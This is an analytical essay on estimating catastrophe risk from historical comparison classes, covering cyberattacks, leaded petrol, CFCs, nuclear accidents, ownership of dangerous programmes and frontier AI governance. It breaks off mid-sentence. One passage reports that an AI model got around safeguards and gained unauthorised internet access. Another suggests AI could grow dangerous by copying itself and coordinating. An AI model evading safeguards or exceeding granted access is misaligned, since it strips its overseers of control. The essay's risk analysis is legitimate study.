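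Learning from accidents, as airlines do, works only if society can survive each one. Suppose a technology starts with a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and engineers halve the risk after every accident. Four accidents would bring the risk below 1%. An industry can recover from four crashes, but if each accident killed a tenth of humanity, nobody would accept learning this way.

Engineers could still make a more dangerous technology safe by learning from accidents if small failures came first and had the same causes as large ones. Of the 51 accidents in IATA's count for 2025, 43 killed nobody, and investigators can learn from those too. But the most common types were tail strikes, landing gear trouble, aircraft leaving the runway and damage on the ground. IATA counted no accidents that year from loss of control in flight, a leading cause of deaths. Engineers may therefore learn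 little from a long list of minor accidents about the kind that kills the most people.

### Correlated failures

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals lose their computers on a typical day, and more than 30 would do so on the same day less than once in 10,000 years. Now suppose all 1,000 depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing each day. All the hospitals then lose their computers together on about one day in 100, and none do on the other days. The average is ten hospitals a day in both cases, so a base rate per hospital would not show the difference. A forecaster estimating the risk of losing all the hospitals at once should count failures per supplier or per software update.

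The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017 began with one such supplier. According to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, the malicious program spread through an update to MeDoc, tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used. Ukraine, Britain and the United States blamed the military of Russia, which denied responsibility. The program looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but its purpose was to disable computers.

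Once inside a company's network, NotPetya could spread in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and it carried a tool that collected passwords from one computer and used them to enter others, including patched ones. Another attack, WannaCry, had exploited the same flaw only weeks earlier, hitting Britain's National Health Service and causing about $4 billion in losses, according to Columbia SIPA (2022). Yet millions of computers were still unpatched when NotPetya arrived. Nobody had the power to disconnect every unsafe computer the way regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

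The NotPetya cyberattack nearly left the shipping company Maersk unable to rebuild its network. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that determine who can use which parts of a network. They copied their data to one another, so in theory any of them could replace the rest. *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) quotes a Wired report that staff found backups of almost every other server but none of these. NotPetya had wiped every domain controller except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to London on a hard drive, as Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) recounts. The domain controllers were not independent backups of one another, because one attack could destroy them all.

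The White House put the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Losses reported by six of the largest victims, in a Wired list carried by Zinio, account for about $2.3 billion of that. The drug company Merck reported the most, $870 million. The damage also reached companies that NotPetya never infected. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compared customers of the infected firms with similar companies that had no infected suppliers. It found that losses among customers amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold, and customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered more.

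The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders. The company sent customers a faulty file that made the software look for a 21st item of data where there were only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already received it crashed every time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand.

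Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's faulty file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. By share of machines, the outage was small. Muffett points out in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* that an internet worm disabled up to 10% of connected computers in 1988. But the worm hit only about 6,000 machines, while CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines before it reaches the rest.

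### Why these failures did not kill millions

Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike outage caused deaths on a scale close to catastrophe, for several reasons. A frozen computer does not injure anyone by itself, and people could often carry on without it. Maersk's staff took bookings through WhatsApp, personal email and spreadsheets (Privacy International, *Modest savings on security cost billions in remediation after NotPetya*). Most of the damage was to things that money could replace. Many other systems also kept working. NotPetya did not disable the banks used by affected companies outside Ukraine, so those companies could borrow to get through the disruption. Crosignani and his co-authors warn that an attack that also hit the banks could have been far worse (*Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions*, Liberty Street Economics, 2021).

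Hospitals could tolerate less delay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that NotPetya cut off a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals from its most important computer systems for about a week. Some patients may have died because of delays during this attack or the CrowdStrike outage, but such deaths are hard to distinguish from other hospital deaths. A study of English hospitals during WannaCry found no detectable increase in deaths.

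The prosecutors also accuse the same Russian unit of causing blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Engineers restored the power within hours, partly by going to substations and working the switches by hand. The worst harm software can cause therefore depends on what it controls and whether people can do the job without it. That limit rises as companies connect more machinery, give AI agents control of real systems and stop training staff in manual methods.

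### Slow harm: leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead additive stopped engine knock, in which fuel ignites too early. According to Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), he had already shown that ethanol also worked. General Motors could patent the lead additive but not ethanol, and the newsletter concludes that the company suppressed ethanol for profit. Alfred Sloan, the company's head, claimed that America could not grow enough grain to make the ethanol. Lead was also effective in much smaller amounts, so profit may not have been the only reason, but profit gave the company a strong motive to discount the danger of lead.

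The manufacturers knew from the start that the concentrated additive was poisonous. Pierre du Pont, then president of General Motors, wrote in 1922 that it could cause lead poisoning through the skin, and Midgley took time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. By 1925 at least 15 workers at the plants that made or tested it had died. That year Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, warned that lead in petrol endangered the public as well. The manufacturers replied that nobody had shown that the small amounts in exhaust were harmful, which was true at the time. A government committee studied the question for a few months and found no grounds for a ban, though it asked for more research.

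Industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in people who had little contact with cars or factories and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken common levels for natural ones. Patterson estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would in an unpolluted world. Kehoe's comparison failed because everyone in it had already absorbed lead from pollution.

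The United States began to restrict leaded petrol in the 1970s, about fifty years after Hamilton's warning. One reason was that lead ruined the catalytic converters carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollutants. Between 1976 and 1980, as the amount of lead in petrol fell by about half, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. In 2021, 96 years after the warning, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

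The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The figure is a rough extrapolation, but even half that rate would mean 6 million deaths in a decade. That would meet a threshold of several million deaths but not one of 80 million within ten years. A death count also leaves out the damage lead does to children's brains. American researchers estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the average IQ of people then living in the United States by two to three points.

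### Slow harm: chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. They replaced refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither, so they passed every test for known dangers. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had started asking in 1972 whether CFCs were building up in the air, but there is little sign that it knew about the threat to ozone before Molina and Rowland did. It then disputed their theory for years, while promising to stop production if the evidence showed a danger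 to health.

British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 13 years after the first evidence that these chemicals could deplete ozone, and DuPont announced the next year that it would phase them out. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. CFC manufacturers had less reason to resist than the makers of leaded petrol, because they could sell the substitutes.

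Ozone loss has caused extra skin cancers, but nobody has a reliable count of the deaths. Restricting CFCs averted a greater danger. In a simulation by NASA scientists of a world that never restricted them, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The real ozone layer over Antarctica should recover at around that time. Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so they keep destroying ozone long after emissions stop.

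Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers could have chosen similar chemicals based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic loss of ozone everywhere by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

### Why lists of disasters miss slow harm

Lists of disasters usually record events with a date, a place and a number of victims. Deaths from lead don't fit this format, because each one looks like any other death from heart disease and together they appear only as a small increase in a population's death rate. Someone who searched such a list for leaded petrol might find only the factory poisonings of the 1920s, which killed about 15 people, and conclude that leaded petrol was safer than air travel.

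Products that cause harm slowly need a different exposure unit. A forecaster can list the chemicals and other products that at least 100 million people have used, including those that turned out to be harmless, and count how many caused serious harm within fifty years. This count would miss harm that nobody has measured. It would also reveal little about recent products, which may resemble CFCs in 1960, when they had been on sale for three decades and seemed safe.

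The three patterns call for different precautions:

| | Bounded accidents | Correlated failures | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity ceiling | Hundreds of deaths in an accident, thousands in a deliberate attack | Depends on what the machines control; billions of dollars so far | Millions of deaths over decades, possibly far more |
| Speed | Seconds to hours | Minutes to days | Years to decades |
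| Visibility | Obvious at once | Hidden until the fault or attack spreads, then obvious | Visible only through long-term measurement |
| Correction | Investigate, redesign, ground the model | Withdraw the update, rebuild the machines, release later updates in stages | Replace the product, then wait for the damage to fade |

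## How to compare commercial and state-run programmes

Private companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors had warned about it, and an American company controlled the factory at Bhopal. The Soviet state ran the anthrax laboratory at Sverdlovsk. People can cite such cases to support a distrust of companies or of governments, but the cases don't show which kind of owner is more dangerous. To find that out, we need to compare programmes that differ in ownership and in little else.

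The programmes should handle the same hazard. It is fair to compare a state-owned nuclear power station with a private one, but not with a plutonium factory. The comparison should also use the same unit of exposure, such as accidents per reactor-year, because a government that runs fifty reactors will probably have more accidents than a company that runs two, even if it takes more care with each one.

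Differences in reporting can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose state laboratories report two leaks per 1,000 facility-years and private ones report five. If state laboratories report a tenth of their leaks and private ones report half, the true rates are twenty for state laboratories and ten for private ones.

Analysts should also count accidents separately from intended use. The Hiroshima bomb worked as its designers intended, so the deaths it caused are evidence of what governments do with nuclear weapons, but not of how carefully they handle them. Someone deciding who should own a dangerous technology needs both kinds of evidence, and a combined count would not distinguish careless owners from hostile ones.

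### What firms stand to lose

An accident can cost a company more than it costs the public. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) gives the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as an example. State regulators stopped the owner, General Public Utilities, from earning a return on the plant, and the company had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy electricity elsewhere. The estimated cost of the clean-up was $1 billion. The site's other reactor did not restart until October 1985.

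Insurance premiums give reactor owners a much weaker reason to be careful than the cost of replacing lost electricity after an accident. In 1987 private insurers charged the average American reactor about $800,000 a year. They could cut the premium by up to 20% for a good safety record or raise it by up to 30% for a bad one, a difference of about $400,000 a year. Dubin and Rothwell expected replacement electricity after an accident to cost the owner about $100 million a year, even with customers paying most of the bill.

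The fear of paying compensation stops growing once the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay:

expected cost to the firm = chance of an accident × the smaller of (the damage, the most the firm would have to pay)

Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that would do $200 billion of damage, and its owner is worth $10 billion. The risk costs society an average of $20 million a year but costs the owner only $1 million. The owner therefore has no financial reason to spend $5 million a year on equipment that would remove the risk, although society would gain four times what the equipment costs.

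The law can limit a company's liability even further. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Under the rules of 1987, private insurance covered the first $160 million of damage to the public. The owners of the roughly 100 American reactors would then pay up to $5 million per reactor, which raised the total to about $660 million. Above that, neither the owner nor the companies that built and supplied the reactor owed the public anything. Congress has since raised the total to more than $10 billion. That is still far below the cost of the Fukushima accident, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at about 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion at the time.

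Under the 1987 rules, careful owners also paid as much towards someone else's accident as careless ones did. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how soon the owner of an average plant would install a safety system that regulators had required without setting a deadline. With each owner's share of the bill at $5 million, the modelled owner waited 3.8 years. Raising the share to $65 million cut the wait only to 3.6 years. Adding a 30% discount on that share for owners who had installed the system cut the wait to less than 1.7 years. The exact figures depend on assumed costs and accident rates, but comparing them suggests that charging careless owners more than careful ones works better than charging everyone more.

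Competition can make firms more careful or less careful. A company loses sales if an accident shuts its plant while rivals keep running, but it also loses sales if it delays a product to test it. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient jet in 2010. Boeing promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so its staff had a strong reason to play down the new software that later contributed to two crashes.

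### Governments as operators

A government does not have to make a profit, and it can pay for damage that would bankrupt a company. But it may have goals that feel more urgent than profit. In the 1950s, British engineers at Windscale, a government site that made plutonium for bombs, altered their reactors' fuel to produce tritium for a hydrogen bomb, which ministers wanted to test before an international ban. The changes reduced the reactors' margin of safety. Secrecy about such work also stops other plants from learning about mistakes and neighbours from objecting to them.

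Governments often inspect themselves as well. The US Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to promote and regulate nuclear power. *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay about a history of the industry, describes this conflict. Congress split up the commission in 1974.

Even a separate regulator has less power over a public agency than over a company, for reasons Konisky and Teodoro (2016) give in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. A company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter, but the manager of a public water utility has to persuade politicians, whose voters may not want higher bills. A regulator who fines the utility takes money from the same public the rules protect, and can hardly threaten to close a town's only water supply.

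Public agencies may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, lost a series of court decisions over the harm its Tellico Dam would do to an endangered fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

### Pollution violations at public and private plants

If this account is right, public agencies should break more rules than similar companies and receive lighter penalties. Konisky and Teodoro tested both predictions with American records for over 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The public and private facilities pose fairly similar hazards, because a public hospital and a private one do similar work under the same pollution rules.

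After the researchers adjusted for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty, public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be in serious violation. Both gaps are only about one percentage point, because about 11% of all the plants and hospitals were out of compliance and about 5% were in serious violation.

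Public water utilities had 14% more breaches of health standards than private ones, and 29% more failures to test their water or report the results properly. Konisky and Teodoro consider the testing and reporting failures a better measure of management, because a utility that draws from a dirty river may breach a health standard through no fault of its own.

The evidence for lighter penalties is weaker. When power plants and hospitals broke the rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine public ones than private ones. Public offenders were also slightly less likely to receive other formal penalties, but those differences could be due to chance.

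Public facilities may also have harder jobs, because governments often provide services that no company wants to. Adjusting for local poverty may not fully correct for this. When Konisky and Teodoro included many other kinds of facility that report air pollution, public ones still broke more rules, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the facilities in this larger group were too varied to compare. Konisky cautions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatisation can bring its own problems, such as less accountability.

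The study also measured compliance, which is different from the risk of catastrophe. A utility can break the law by testing its water late without harming anyone, and a plant that follows every rule can still have an accident that the rules don't cover. Careless management might cause both minor violations and rare disasters, but these records cannot show how closely the two are related. Even if public plants were 20% more likely to have a disaster, that difference would be small compared with our uncertainty about the risk itself.

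### Reactors before and after a sale

A study of American reactors comes closer to measuring the risk of disaster. From the late 1990s, many states let power producers compete on price, and about half of the country's commercial reactors passed to independent companies. The previous owners had charged regulated prices that covered their costs and allowed a profit. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

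Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that changed hands with reactors that did not, using a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect of the sale = change at sold reactors − change at unsold reactors

Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others. The others improved half as much, so at most half of the improvement at the sold reactors is due to the sale. The method assumes that without the sales, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

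Hausman found that after the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions than she would have expected without the sales, and their workers received less radiation. Her estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

She attributes the improvement to owners' fear of losing revenue. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells electricity at market prices loses a lot of money whenever it stands idle. The former owners had less to fear because regulators let them recover many of their costs from customers. Better maintenance would keep a reactor running and also prevent accidents. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that the sold reactors also produced more electricity, which fits this explanation.

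Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the effect of the sales on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. An effect that depends on two years of data could be due to chance, although leaving out data also makes a real effect harder to detect. Hausman defended her work in a *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. They disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither analysis found the decline in safety that critics had feared.

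The study tested market incentives, not state ownership. In the United States, a "public utility" is often a private company that serves the public at regulated prices, and most of the sellers were such companies. Governments owned a few of the reactors, including two that New York State's power authority sold in 2000, but too few to support a conclusion about state ownership.

In a summary of her research, Hausman (2014) warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. Without one, an owner might keep an unsafe reactor running because every day of operation is profitable. An owner about to close a plant might also skip repairs because there are no future profits to protect. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with more common safety problems.

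The result may not apply to other countries either. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied how similar market reforms affected reactor reliability around the world. The effects varied widely, and the clearest successes were in the United States and Canada. Reliability differs from safety, but Hausman's explanation depends on owners improving both through better management.

### Five nuclear accidents

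Of the five best-known nuclear accidents, three happened at state-run sites and two at private ones.

| Accident | Operator | Cause | Disclosure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, Soviet Union, 1957 | State, for weapons | Cooling failed in a tank of radioactive waste, which exploded | The government denied it until 1989 | More than 10,000 people had to move; the number of cancers is uncertain |
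| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | State, for weapons | Fuel caught fire while operators were heating the reactor to release energy stored in its graphite | Within days, but the full report stayed secret until 1988 | About 240 cancers, by one estimate |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Private, for electricity | A valve stuck open, and operators misread the signs and cut the flow of cooling water | Within hours, though the company played it down | No detectable deaths |
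| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | State, for electricity | A test made a badly designed reactor unstable | Two days later, after Sweden detected the fallout | About 30 deaths within months, and thousands to tens of thousands of later cancer deaths by most estimates |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Private, for electricity | A tsunami flooded the backup power supply | At once, but the company avoided the word "meltdown" for two months | One death that the government attributes to radiation, and more than 2,000 linked to the evacuation |

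Mayak and Windscale made plutonium for bombs, so they fail the test of matching hazards, even though including them makes the state-run sites seem to have done more harm and hidden more of it. Excluding them leaves one state-run power station and two private ones, and the comparison then depends on what we count. Private operators had more sites where fuel melted, each side had one large release of radioactive material, and the state-run station caused far more deaths from radiation. Three accidents are too few to tell us which kind of operator is safer, and we would also need to know how many reactor-years each kind had accumulated.

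France's state-controlled utility, EDF, has run power reactors for more than 2,000 reactor-years without a large release, which suggests that the Soviet record does not represent state ownership in general. However, this does not show that EDF is unusually safe, because at the worldwide rate of one large release per 10,000 reactor-years, a utility would have about an 80% chance of having none in 2,000 reactor-years.

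The causes of the accidents also do not divide neatly by ownership. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, Blandford and May (2012) point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl began inside the plant and human error worsened them, while an earthquake and tsunami caused the one at Fukushima.

At both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, operators lacked a warning that others in their industry could have given them. In 1977, the kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the staff there had also cut the cooling water too early. Nobody made sure that the Three Mile Island crew learned of it. Soviet engineers had discovered by 1983 that inserting a reactor's control rods, which should shut it down, could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not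 know this when they pressed the shutdown button. Secrecy made the Soviet failure worse, but an industry of private companies also failed to pass on what it knew. After an accident, engineers abroad commonly respond that "we don't build our reactors that way", according to Blandford and May.

In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the private company that ran the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible there. Managers asked for further study instead of building a higher sea wall, and the company did not act on the warning before the 2011 accident. Japanese law sets no cap on what a reactor's owner must pay after an accident, so a liability limit like Price-Anderson's cannot explain the decision. But TEPCO could not have paid the whole cost, so the government financed the compensation and took control of the company in 2012. Removing a legal cap does little to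 change a company's incentives if the possible damage far exceeds its assets.

Disclosure seems to depend more on the political system than on ownership. The British government published a summary of its Windscale inquiry but withheld the full report, partly because Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. The Soviet government hid the Mayak explosion. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, also concealed information. It admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years, and in 2016 that its president had told staff not to say "meltdown" during the Fukushima accident. But Japan has a free press, so TEPCO could not hide the accident itself.

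### The most dangerous work

Governments have a worse accident record partly because they do the most dangerous work. No company would have made plutonium in the 1940s without a government to buy it, and a company working to the government's deadline might have had the same accidents. Comparing all state nuclear sites with all private ones would therefore measure the danger of making bombs as much as the effect of ownership.

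A count of accidents at Mayak would leave out some of the harm the plant caused. Between 1949 and 1956, its managers deliberately discharged radioactive waste into the Techa River, though they did not aim to harm the villagers downstream who drank the water.

The difference between companies and governments is much clearer for intended use than for accidents. Governments own every nuclear weapon, and they ran the largest biological weapons programmes. Companies have supplied parts and built factories, but none has assembled such an arsenal for itself. Governments have enemies to deter and the legal power to keep weapons that they forbid to everyone else. A large nuclear war could kill 1% of humanity, and no nuclear accident has come close to that. Even if governments run power stations about as safely as companies do, there is still reason to worry about what they might do with a technology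 that has military uses.

### Mixed forms

Many programmes are neither purely commercial nor purely state-run, so it helps to ask who operates the technology, who inspects it, who can order it stopped and who pays for any damage.

The US government owned the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, but private contractors ran it. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969, when Dow Chemical was the contractor. Rockwell later took over, and the FBI raided the site in 1989. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. But the government had agreed to cover its contractors' liability for nuclear damage, so taxpayers paid when neighbours settled a lawsuit against both companies for $375 million in 2016. The site had the secrecy and urgency of a state weapons programme, and its private operators had little to fear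 from lawsuits. In 1988 Congress restored some of the incentive to operate safely by letting the Department of Energy fine such contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules.

Employees of Boeing, a private company, did much of the government's work of checking the 737 MAX's design. The American aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. During development, Boeing made the software that pushed the nose down more powerful, but important officials at the regulator did not learn of the change. In an internal survey in 2016, two years before the first crash, 39% of the employees who responded reported possible undue pressure while doing such checks.

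Boeing was a private company with a separate regulator, yet it largely inspected itself, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had. Delegating inspection has an advantage, since a manufacturer's engineers usually know the product best, but their careers depend on the manufacturer. The regulator at least kept the power to ground the aircraft, although it was slow to use it.

### Who runs frontier AI

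Private companies develop the most capable American AI systems. The main ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Some are under growing pressure from investors. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026.

Governments buy from commercial AI developers and, to a limited extent, inspect their models. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies have agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release.

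In June 2026 President Donald Trump said the American government might take shares in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. Owning shares would let taxpayers benefit from the companies' success, but it would also give the government a financial reason to be lenient with them, because ordering OpenAI to stop training a dangerous model would reduce the value of the government's shares.

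On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories were the five AI developers and Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

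- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.
- A team inside the company checks whether the monitoring and safeguards work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of the company's board receives the results and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. It does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or require a single method of testing. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that Trump praised the arrangement as "tremendous self-policing". The text leaves room for later laws, but for now the accord resembles the system that certified the 737 MAX, except that no regulator can take the product out of use. An outside auditor would improve on purely internal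 checks, but one who depends on a company for access and future work may hesitate to criticise it, and cannot order it to stop.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he also suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that large companies can absorb more easily than start-ups.

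Sacks may be right about the costs, but the companies' behaviour suggests that competition is also an obstacle to caution. OpenAI paused much of its training and evaluation in September after a model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, as reported in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It wants common standards so that developers who take more time over safety do not fall behind. Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. These delays show that a company can slow down on its own, though they are short. A rule that applied only to large developers would not cover smaller ones whose models people can download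 and modify.

### Arguments for and against state control

Some people want the state to go beyond regulating AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission wanted to beat China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues for public ownership so that a few very rich men do not control it. A government could take over the companies and achieve one of these aims without the other.

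State control has some advantages for safety. A single national project could end the race between American companies, so a developer would no longer lose customers to a domestic rival by delaying. The project could protect its models with the security that governments use for weapons designs. It would also put responsibility on an institution that can raise taxes to pay for damage, whereas an AI company could go bankrupt after an accident and leave most of the victims without compensation. But no government could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity.

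Opponents of government control doubt that governments would use it well. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control in the name of safety or security. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. Governments took control of nuclear weapons, for example, and few people would prefer a private market in them.

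The record of state programmes provides a better argument against a state-run project. The government would be inspecting itself, and Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that regulators are somewhat more lenient with public agencies even when the stakes are low. Secrecy would make outside review harder. A national project could also replace a race between companies with a race between states, and a government may hurry even when its rival is far behind, as the wartime fear of a German bomb showed. The people running a state AI project would also be more likely to treat military use as its main purpose.

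The case for leaving AI in private hands is incomplete too. Hausman's results are encouraging about private companies, but only where a regulator can close an unsafe plant and an accident stops the owner from earning money. An AI company may be able to keep selling its existing models after a laboratory failure, and the accord gives no outsider the power to stop it. Amodei's proposal would create that power without making the government the developer, so it would come closer than either the accord or nationalisation to the conditions under which private reactor owners have done well. Its success would depend on whether a regulator can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm, and whether the government would be willing to stop a company whose models its armed forces use.

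## How to turn a comparison class into a probability

A record is easiest to turn into a probability when it contains events to count. Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and compared each death toll with the world's population at the time. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Eleven events in about 520 years is a base rate of about 2% a year.

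People usually need a forecast for longer than a year. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one. Multiplying 2% by ten gives 20%, which is close enough for a decade. For a century, multiplying gives an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 87%.

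Raising the threshold to 10% of humanity cuts the rate to about 0.2% a year, or 2% per decade. Steinhardt gets this figure from a pattern in the larger events, in which a disaster ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. If the pattern also held for smaller disasters, an event killing 0.1% of humanity would happen about every five years, but his lists contain one only about every twelve years. Either historians missed many of the smaller disasters or the pattern is wrong for them, in which case it may also be wrong for the largest ones.

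The 2% figure is uncertain too. With only eleven events, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4% a year. The number of recorded disasters also jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which should have become rarer as farming improved. Historians probably recorded more of the later disasters, and starting the count in 1500 only partly corrects for this. No event has passed the 1% mark since the Chinese famine that ended in 1961. Better food supplies may have lowered the rate for good, but even at an unchanged 2% a year there would be a 27% chance of 65 years without a catastrophe.

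Years may also be the wrong unit of exposure. The world economy has doubled about as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries. If catastrophes occurred at a steady rate per doubling, they should be far more frequent per year now than before 1900. Steinhardt saw no sign of this in his data, though he did not study it closely.

All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt concludes that the mere arrival of new technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have invented many things and none has caused a catastrophe of this size. His conclusion depends partly on how he sorts the events. He counts the Second World War as a war, although aircraft and tanks helped make it so deadly. But his argument still puts the burden on anyone who thinks a particular invention is different to explain why.

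He looks for what past catastrophes had in common. To kill people everywhere, something has to start out enormous, like a change in the climate, or be able to grow, as a disease does by copying itself and an army does by coordinating people. He thinks AI could grow in both ways, since a program can copy itself and AI systems could learn to work together. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, the historical base rate gives about a 5% chance over 25 years, and he adds another 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgement.

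### When the feared event has never happened

A record with no events is harder to use. Suppose people have feared that each of ten inventions would cause a catastrophe, and none has. Dividing zero by ten gives a risk of zero, but this record doesn't show that there is no risk, just as ten safe crossings of a busy road don't show that crossing it is perfectly safe.

Statisticians deal with this by starting from a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the risk before looking at the record. Let *p* now be the chance that one threatening invention causes a catastrophe. A convenient kind of prior, called a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, gives each possible value of *p* a weight proportional to

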